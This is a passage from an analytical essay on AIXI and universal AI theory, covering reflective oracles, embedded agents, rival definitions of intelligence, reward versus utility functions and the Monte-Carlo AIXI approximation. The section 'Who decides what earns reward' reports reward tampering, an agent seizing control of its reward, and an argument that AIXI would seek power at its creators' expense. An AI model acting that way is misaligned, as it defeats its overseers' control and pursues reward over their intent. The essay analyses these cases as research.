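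None of these models explains why an agent would want to become more intelligent. AIXI already has unlimited computing power, so a faster processor is of no use to it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. One is recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. AIXI may describe the result of this process, but it cannot represent an agent going through it.

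### Reflective oracles

The most successful repair deals with other agents of equal power. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can use the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

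Without the random answers, such an oracle could not exist. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A certain yes would make that probability 0, and a certain no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability *t*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *t*. The only consistent value is *t* = ½, which makes the program's probability exactly one half, the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. If the query is about 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time.

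The oracle's answers are therefore a fixed point, meaning they remain correct when the programs they describe react to them. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that such a fixed point exists for all programs at once.

The same thing happens between two agents. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability greater than one half, then makes the better reply. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would show tails, so the first would show tails too, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the first player is more likely to show tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore show heads exactly half the time, although neither set out to randomise. This is the game's Nash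 equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's ordinary programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. An agent can find another agent's probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle whether they exceed ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. It can choose its own best action in a similar way. A program with the oracle can therefore generate an environment that contains a reflective AIXI, so that environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and no hierarchy of ever stronger oracles is needed.

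Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used this construction to study agents that do not know what game they are playing. They proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and give a solution. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Ordinary Bayesian agents also approach equilibrium if they know the game and play it repeatedly.

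These agents are closer to real computers than the word "oracle" suggests, because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI, and they call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach.

Reflective AIXI keeps the universal prior's form and the maximisation of expected reward, but replaces the set of hypotheses. The designer has to choose an oracle as well as a reference machine, because many oracles satisfy the definition and nobody has identified a natural one. All the agents have to use the same oracle. An agent that uses Thompson sampling departs further from AIXI, since it no longer always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even with these changes, the agents still have unlimited computing power and do not model their own hardware as part of the world.

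### One prior for actions and percepts

A more direct approach is to stop treating the agent's actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history, actions included. Each hypothesis *λ* is now a program that generates both the actions and the percepts. When the agent considers an action *a* after a history *h*, the weight of each program changes:

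$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}$$

Here $\lambda(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the program gave to the action, and $\xi(a\mid h)$ is the average over all programs. A program gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than this average. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about the world, whereas in AIXI an action provides no evidence until the environment responds.

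The agent's actions are still not computable, so the history as a whole comes from a source outside the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which every percept repeats the action before it. Even so, they use an earlier theorem about Solomonoff induction to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer. AIXI's own mixture does not fail here, because it takes the actions as given and only has to learn the rule that connects them with the percepts.

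Part of the trouble is that some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than one. If we rescale them to add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result is also limited, because its proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick those actions itself. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments. It keeps Solomonoff's prior almost unchanged, but lacks AIXI's proof that the agent learns to predict the consequences of its own policy.

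### Universes instead of environments

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, combine both ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions together with everything else and that can query an oracle. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings. One version uses a reflective oracle, and another uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the predictor that all the agents share. That predictor is an average over programs that can query it, so its existence again depends on a fixed point, which they prove exists.

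| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | What a given program will output | What the shared predictor expects next |
| Programs that run forever without answering | The oracle assigns their probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Planning | Unlimited | A finite number of steps, which can grow over time |

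Meulemans and colleagues prove that in both versions, a universe containing such agents is among the agents' hypotheses, provided the rest of the universe meets the same conditions. In the second version, this holds for agents that approximate the best plan more and more closely. The agents' predictions of each other and of themselves therefore converge on the truth.

Actions are evidence here too, which changes what is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Now suppose that, whichever move it considers, an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the other player running the same program and making the same move, and 0.4 to the other player tossing a coin. The expected score is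 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

The universal prior favors such beliefs because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior links agents with their surroundings in this way on every reference machine.

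Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its action brings about, and so should defect, since its choice does not cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory. They argue that the causal theory suits an agent that acts from outside the universe, but that an agent inside it should not ignore what its choice reveals. This disagreement is about what an ideal agent should do, so it is a conceptual problem in the sense of Hutter's claim, and AIXI's formula does not settle it for an agent with copies.

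This is more a replacement for AIXI than a repair, because although the prior still favours short programs and the agent still maximises reward, the hypotheses, the role of actions and the standard of rational choice differ. Some of AIXI's problems also remain. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of priors makes each agent's policy look best to that agent, just as a dogmatic prior does for AIXI. Embedding could make this worse, because an agent may treat deviating from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals. They describe the shared oracle as a form of "precomputed consistency", which real agents that meet as strangers would not have.

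### Trusting one's future self

Wyeth proposes a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, which looks only one action ahead and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It can therefore learn that a radioactive room will make it misbehave, without the special recalculation that hardened AIXI needs. But such an agent can also doubt its future actions when it shouldn't.

Wyeth illustrates this with a swimmer who wants to reach another island. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The swimmer is excellent and would choose to swim once in the water. AIXI plans both steps, so it jumps in and swims. Self-reflective AIXI jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim afterwards. If it has never jumped, it may have no evidence that it would swim, and if it stays on the island, it never gets any.

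Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for agents with a universal prior that plan any fixed number of steps ahead, there is a reference machine and a computable environment in which they never learn to act as well as their own beliefs would allow. Wyeth published a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked it as broken. An agent that plans every step assumes that nothing will interfere with it, while one that predicts its own actions can get stuck. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

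He also doubts that "how should an embedded agent with unlimited computing power act?" is a well-defined question. Any agent inside a universe with limited computing power must itself be limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be what he calls a "theory of nothing". One could instead define the ideal as what agents approach as computing power grows. But an agent and its surroundings could gain computing power at different rates, and the result might depend on which gains it faster.

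## Whether maximising reward is what intelligence means

Hutter's reduction assumes that being intelligent means collecting as much reward as possible across all computable environments, so repairing AIXI to model itself as part of its world would not show that it is the right ideal. Legg and Hutter made the main argument for this assumption in the 2007 paper that introduced their score.

### From ten definitions to one

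Legg and Hutter start by quoting ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology, including the capacity to learn from experience and the ability to solve new problems. They see a similar perspective in these definitions, all of which involve an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also find a common emphasis on success, which implies a goal, and on learning, which implies that the individual does not know the situation in advance. They combine these features into an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

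Other definitions fit less neatly, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that lists abilities like reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already covers these abilities, since an agent that lacked one of them would succeed in fewer environments. They object to definitions that mention "knowledge" or "abstract thinking" because those terms would then need definitions too, and because a definition that required only knowledge might count a library as intelligent.

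This is a sensible way to look for a common core, but Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they were alike, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that psychologists in general share this concept. The definitions are also about people. Legg and Hutter themselves extended the idea from the situations people face to every environment that a program can generate. They argue that any narrower list of tasks would reflect somebody's culture or species, whereas computation is the same for everyone. They exclude incomputable environments partly because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them. These are good reasons to call the measure "universal" in the sense of not being tied to humans, but they don't show that the ordinary concept of intelligence extends that far.

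One of Legg and Hutter's examples does support averaging over many environments. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, and saying no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, so a dim player who has missed the pattern may survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows. A test in this game alone would favour the dim player, but their average favours the sensible one because it gives more weight to games with shorter descriptions, such as those in which "yes" keeps winning the note.

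### Tables, understanding and consciousness

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table like the one in Aaronson's essay to object to purely behavioural definitions. A machine that takes every reply from the table behaves intelligently, but most people would say it has no intelligence of its own.

The objection is an even bigger problem for the Legg-Hutter score. Suppose Block's machine uses a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of up to *N* cycles, and does nothing after that. Total reward is at most 1 in every environment the score includes, so the reward still to come after cycle *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With a long enough table, the machine's score can therefore be arbitrarily close to AIXI's, which is the maximum, and by this measure the machine would be almost as intelligent as anything could be.

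Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they do not care whether a machine succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. One could exclude the table by requiring a compressed representation of the subject, as the computer scientist David Dowe proposed for the Turing test, but then the definition would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Their reply is adequate for Hutter's purpose, since someone who wants a machine that can do anything would be content with the table if it could exist. It is less satisfying to someone who wants to know what makes a mind intelligent.

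John Searle objected that a machine could perform well without understanding anything. He imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside believed he knew the language, though he understood none of it. Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, their score already measures it in part, and if not, it makes no difference to someone who wants a powerful machine.

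Legg and Hutter give the same answer about consciousness, emotion and free will. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives it some support, finding that various theories of the function of consciousness imply specific cognitive abilities. If such a theory is right, a machine without those abilities would score lower. Legg and Hutter also say that consciousness would matter more to them if someone proved an upper limit on the score of any feasible machine and humans scored above it. Humans would then have some incomputable ingredient, perhaps consciousness. Legg and Hutter knew of no such limit.

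The definition does not cover experience that has no effect on behaviour. That omission is reasonable in a theory of what machines can achieve, but a machine's score would not show whether it could suffer.

### Environments that nobody lives in

Another objection is that an average over all computable environments may have little to do with ours. Some critics go further and argue that general intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that their weights are not equal, which answers this version of the objection.

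In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) add that an agent that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they classify Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". But a high score does not require an even division. The weights of all environments add up to at most one, so the total weight of those above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises, and an agent can neglect the most complex ones with little loss of score. The definition also gives even very simple agents a score, so it makes sense even if no agent can reach the maximum.

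A different problem is that the weights make most of the particular tasks people want done count for almost nothing in the score. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 100 bits to describe contributes at most about 10<sup>−30</sup>. A hospital ward takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so two agents that differed only in how well they ran that ward could have scores that agreed to thirty decimal places. It is still plausible, as Legg and Hutter expect, that a high-scoring agent would be powerful and flexible, because it must do well in most simple and moderately complex environments.

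Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks "of current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that changes only the probabilities. They concede that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI would eventually win as the set broadened, given the same training data. Under both the strict and the softer version, somebody has to decide which tasks are of human interest, because the formula doesn't specify them.

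### Chollet's alternative

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the best-known rival measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of video-game situations with a good move for each, then handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it would play superbly, although it would hardly generalise. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, beat top players, but within days of its public release weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

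Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Given the same starting knowledge and practice, a more intelligent system acquires more skill. To make this precise, he separates the learning system from the program it produces for a task, as one might separate an engineer from the chess program they wrote. He uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how much of the final skill the system had to work out for itself.

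Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, *I* the system before training, and *T* the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Write $K(S\mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when *x* is available. Two of Chollet's quantities are then

$$\text{priors}=\frac{K(S)-K(S\mid I)}{K(S)},\qquad \text{generalisation difficulty}=\frac{K(S\mid T,I)}{K(S)}.$$

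Suppose that the solution *S* is 1,000 bits long. If it takes 600 bits to produce *S* from the untrained system, the priors are 0.4, because the system already contained 40% of the solution. If it takes only 300 bits when *T*, the simplest solution to the training examples, is also available, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3, because the untrained system and *T* together leave 30% of the solution missing.

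A third quantity, experience, is the sum of the relevant new information the system receives at each step of its training. If one learner masters a task in 10 steps and another needs 100 steps of the same course, only the first 10 count for the fast learner, but all 100 count for the slow one. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* describes the measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience and prior knowledge that went into them. The evaluator also assigns each task a value, which Chollet calls subjective.

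Chollet offers this definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one. He also built ARC, a set of visual puzzles that presuppose only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a grasp of objects and small numbers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

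### Where the two measures conflict

The contrast between skill and learning overstates the conflict. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework loses reward while it is still finding out what to do, so slow learning lowers its score. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that one should compare AIXI with a neural network's architecture and training method, not with a trained network.

Chollet argues that the simplest account of the past can be a bad preparation for the future. Suppose a learner sees the point −0.75 labelled "false" and the point 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both, but gives the wrong answer if −0.1 turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. This argument, too, conflicts less with Solomonoff induction than it seems to, because Solomonoff induction would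 keep both rules and give the longer one less weight.

The main disagreement is over built-in knowledge. The table of AIXI's actions gets nearly the highest possible Legg-Hutter score but hardly any credit from Chollet, because its answers are built in and it has almost nothing left to work out. Yet for the first *N* cycles it behaves exactly like AIXI, whose short formula contains no information about any particular task. Of the two measures, only Chollet's can distinguish machines that always act alike.

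Chollet, like Wang, thinks that finding a solution takes intelligence and running it afterwards does not. He has good reason to look beyond behaviour, because a test of a real machine covers only a few tasks, and knowing how the machine acquired its skill helps predict how it will do on the rest. This reason is weaker for the ideal table, which already has an answer for every situation in its first *N* cycles. Chollet's measure is therefore better for judging real systems, while Legg and Hutter's more naturally describes what an unlimited agent should do.

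Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks a measure of intelligence should include. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would not survive on Venus, and nobody thinks a measure of fitness should include survival there. He argues that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of towns by eye, but when psychologists ask them for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest town. Chollet concludes that aiming for general intelligence in an absolute sense is "conceptually unsound", and he explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

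If Chollet is right, the formula lacks a necessary judgement about which tasks matter. But he leaves that judgement to the evaluator, so he has not solved the conceptual problem either. His measure also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it depends on a reference machine and nobody can calculate it exactly.

### The dispute over the word "general"

A similar disagreement became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are specialised and only imagine they are general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that one of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they cannot keep enough possible continuations in mind.

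Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and current AI models as approximate Turing machines. He thought the invention of chess was more remarkable than people's imperfect play.

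LeCun and three co-authors replied in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that they do not confuse the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain were equivalent to a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

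Hassabis's argument has a gap that Goldfeder and colleagues do not mention. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but learning the right program from data is harder. Legg proved in 2006 that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence, so no computable system, whether a brain or an AI model, can learn everything computable from observation alone.

This does not show that LeCun is right to say general intelligence makes no sense. Generality is a matter of degree on the Legg-Hutter scale, and also for Chollet within the range of tasks he cares about. A human can be far more general than a chess program and far less general than AIXI. LeCun's better argument is that, with limited resources, it makes sense to concentrate on tasks that matter.

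Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports a similar view from LeCun, that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge. But the proposal depends on which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. They reject Legg and Hutter's account of which tasks count but don't offer their own.

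### Who decides what earns reward

All these measures compare how well systems do at tasks, so someone must first decide what doing well means. That choice can change the ranking completely. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success meant having as many offspring as possible.

AIXI's definition specifies how to pursue a goal but leaves the choice of goal to whoever designs the environment.

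The arrangement works only while the reward matches what the designer wants. Soares and Dewey raise the case of an agent that can tamper with the device that issues its reward. In that environment, an agent that sets its own reward to the maximum gets a higher Legg-Hutter score than one that keeps doing the intended task, and more computing power would not change the ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the framework would become "meaningless" if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum, perhaps as people do when they take drugs. They thought a more accurate model would contain a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made this system part of the environment, but an agent that can affect its environment may also be able to affect the goal system.

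Wyeth and Hutter now use this problem as a reason to go beyond reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they cite a 2022 argument by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, and write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

### Replacing reward with a utility function

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards, an idea that Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis. Others have worked out conditions under which this holds, but Wyeth and Hutter note that such results typically assume that the future depends only on the present state. AIXI is defined without that assumption, for environments in which an event in the first cycle can matter a million cycles later.

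The designer can supply a utility function, which gives a number to each complete history of actions and observations, so the environment does not have to send rewards. The agent keeps the universal prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Special cases include ordinary AIXI and an agent that seeks surprising observations for their own sake.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and its utility is 1 − 1/*t* if it presses in cycle *t* and 0 if it never presses. Pressing in cycle 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing, so no policy is best. The continuity condition in Wyeth and Hutter's theorem rules out such cases.

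Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. Such a program might assign a probability of 0.5 to one observation and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.2 unassigned. No general method can remove all such programs. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The designer then has the harder task of deciding how good it is for a history to end at each point.

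Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, the history goes on, but the hypothesis gives no information about how. They examine an agent that assumes the worst, assigning the missing probability to the continuation with the lowest utility. They formalise this with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to one.

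One of their examples shows that the choice of interpretation can reverse an agent's decision. In each cycle the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the program's output before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so on the ignorance reading the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per cycle.

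| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Both columns use the same hypothesis and the same rewards. In the death column, the chance of still receiving rewards halves every cycle, so action 2 is a poor choice. In the ignorance column, action 2 never yields less than action 1 and sometimes yields more.

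The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. They differ again if rewards can be negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* found that agents whose rewards are all negative will seek to die, because no losses follow death. On the ignorance reading, the same agent would expect the largest possible loss in every remaining cycle and would have no such reason to seek death.

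Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a real chance of death. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage because it lets a program approach the agent's expected utility from below for a wide class of utility functions. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. Even an infinitely fast computer that could evaluate both columns of the table could not determine which one the agent should use.

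### Whether choosing the goal is part of the AI problem

Hutter could reply that choosing goals was never part of the AI problem, just as a car manufacturer does not have to decide where its customers will drive. If intelligence is the ability to pursue whatever goal someone supplies, leaving the goal open does not make AIXI's definition incomplete. General utility functions strengthen this reply because they let the designer supply many more kinds of goal.

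The reply conflicts with Hutter's own case for the reduction, which starts from the observation that nobody has said exactly what a program that drives a car would have to achieve. AIXI does not fill that gap, because somebody still has to write down a reward or utility function for good driving, which means weighing speed against safety and deciding what counts as harm. The reward for chess is obvious, but chess was already a computational problem without AIXI.

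A human supervisor could reward good driving without defining it. This helps because recognising good driving is much easier than describing it, and AIXI could learn to drive well from experience. But Hutter faulted the Turing test for depending on a person's informal judgement, and a supervisor's reward depends on that judgement too. An agent that maximises this reward will also pursue whatever the supervisor rewards by mistake, and will take control of the reward if doing so yields more of it.

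The reduction therefore does not solve the conceptual problem of specifying the goal, at least for the tasks that first made AI look like more than computation. General utility functions do not solve it either, because someone must still define outcomes such as a passenger arriving unhurt, or the amount of diamond in the world, as functions of the agent's actions and observations.

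## Whether the definition has helped to build AI systems

A definition that leaves the choice of goal to someone else could still be useful to engineers. If Hutter has reduced AI to a computational problem, people who start from his definition and look for ways to compute it should make progress. AIXItl could not be used to test this because it is far too slow to run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011), which Hutter co-wrote, was the first serious test. It presented an approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation.

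### A version of AIXI that runs

AIXI uses a mixture of all programs to learn and an expectimax search to plan. Veness and colleagues replaced both with methods that need less computation.

For learning, they used context trees instead of programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. The smallest tree doesn't use the recent bits and only counts how often 0 and 1 have occurred. A larger tree keeps one set of counts for when the last bit was 0 and another for when it was 1. Bigger trees also use the bit before that, and so on up to a maximum depth.

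There are 458,330 different trees with a depth of up to five, and the agent used depths of 32 to 96. It could still average over all of them exactly, thanks to context-tree weighting, a method from data compression. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the rule for a context *n*:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(h_n)+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

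Here $h_n$ is the list of bits that have followed the context *n*, and KT is the probability of that list when each bit is predicted only from the counts of earlier 0s and 1s in it. $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the values of $P$ for the two contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ is KT. The two factors of 1/2 give equal weight to stopping and branching again, so trees with more branches get less weight, much as longer programs do under the universal prior. Each new bit changes the values only for the contexts that match the recent history, one at each depth.

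With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees, and each starts with a weight of one half. Suppose a 0 is followed by the eight bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree ignores the last bit and predicts a 1 with probability 0.5, because four of the eight bits are 1s. The second tree uses the last bit, which is a 0, and a 1 followed each of the four earlier 0s. KT adds half a count to each possibility, so this tree predicts a 1 with probability 4.5/5, or 0.9. It also assigned the eight bits 70 times the probability that the first tree did, so its weight is now 70/71, and the mixture predicts a 1 with probability about 0.89.

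The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. It uses the mixture to simulate the environment's responses one cycle at a time, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried. Once it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it acts at random up to the planning horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it takes the action with the highest average reward. As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge to the values that a full expectimax search over the same horizon would give.

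### What it learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. In one, it played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock again after winning a round with it. The best strategy is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to play paper after each loss. This earns 0.25 per round on average, which is what the agent scored.

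In another task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. If the agent listens once and then opens the other door, the expected reward from opening it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, the other door is safe with a probability of 97%, and the expected reward from opening it is about 6.7. The agent therefore has to learn to give up some reward for information. In an extended version, it must also stand up before it can open a door, and it can hear the tiger only while sitting.

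The following table gives what the agent needed for nearly optimal play in six of the tasks, and its score:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Time per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
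| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The poker score matches the theoretical maximum of 1/18 against that opponent, but the agent needed millions of cycles to learn a game with a three-card deck. On these tasks it did at least as well as two other general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ.

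The largest task was a version of Pacman in which the player cannot see the whole maze. The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states, and nobody knows the best policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

These results show that one can build a working program by starting from AIXI's equation, which Veness and colleagues had described as an open question. The equation also shaped their design. An earlier program, BLHT, used similar trees but gave them equal prior weights and predicted with the single most probable one. Following AIXI, Veness and colleagues gave smaller trees more prior weight and averaged over all of them, which gave a stronger guarantee that the predictions would converge.

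But the program lacked much of what makes AIXI general. It could do well only where a context tree of limited depth predicts the environment, and its designers thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the reward given up, but working this out over a long horizon was intractable, so the designers made the agent act at random some of the time. For each task, they also chose the depth, the horizon and the amount of random exploration. In most of the tasks, a much simpler planner that only compared the possible first actions did about as well. The clear exception was the extended tiger task, where the simpler planner averaged −0.97. Veness and colleagues suspected that their tasks depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning.

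### Hundreds of arcade games

In his 2012 survey, Hutter called the approximation a "practical breakthrough" that finally muted the criticism that his work was only a theory. He wrote that "it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn" the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s, and he thought a variant of the approximation probably could.

A single algorithm did learn dozens of Atari games within three years, but it used a different method. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 of the games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used the same network design and settings for every game and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. By 2020 a successor, Agent57, had beaten the human benchmark in all 57 games in a standard set.

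DQN trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no universal prior, mixture of hypotheses or search through possible futures. Its basic method, Q-learning, dates from 1989, eleven years before Hutter defined AIXI.

The main obstacle for context trees was the size of the input. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels in up to 128 colours, or about 235,000 bits, while the approximation of AIXI predicted each bit from at most 96 earlier ones. A neural network can learn which patterns of pixels matter. The AIXI equation does not show how to do this, because AIXI has unlimited computation and can consider every program. Hutter was right that one algorithm could learn the games, but learning which patterns matter made this possible, and the definition had not led anyone to that method.

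However, Joel Veness and David Silver, two of Hutter's co-authors on the approximation, also co-wrote the DQN paper. So did Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Veness had also helped to create the collection of Atari games that DQN's designers used to test it.

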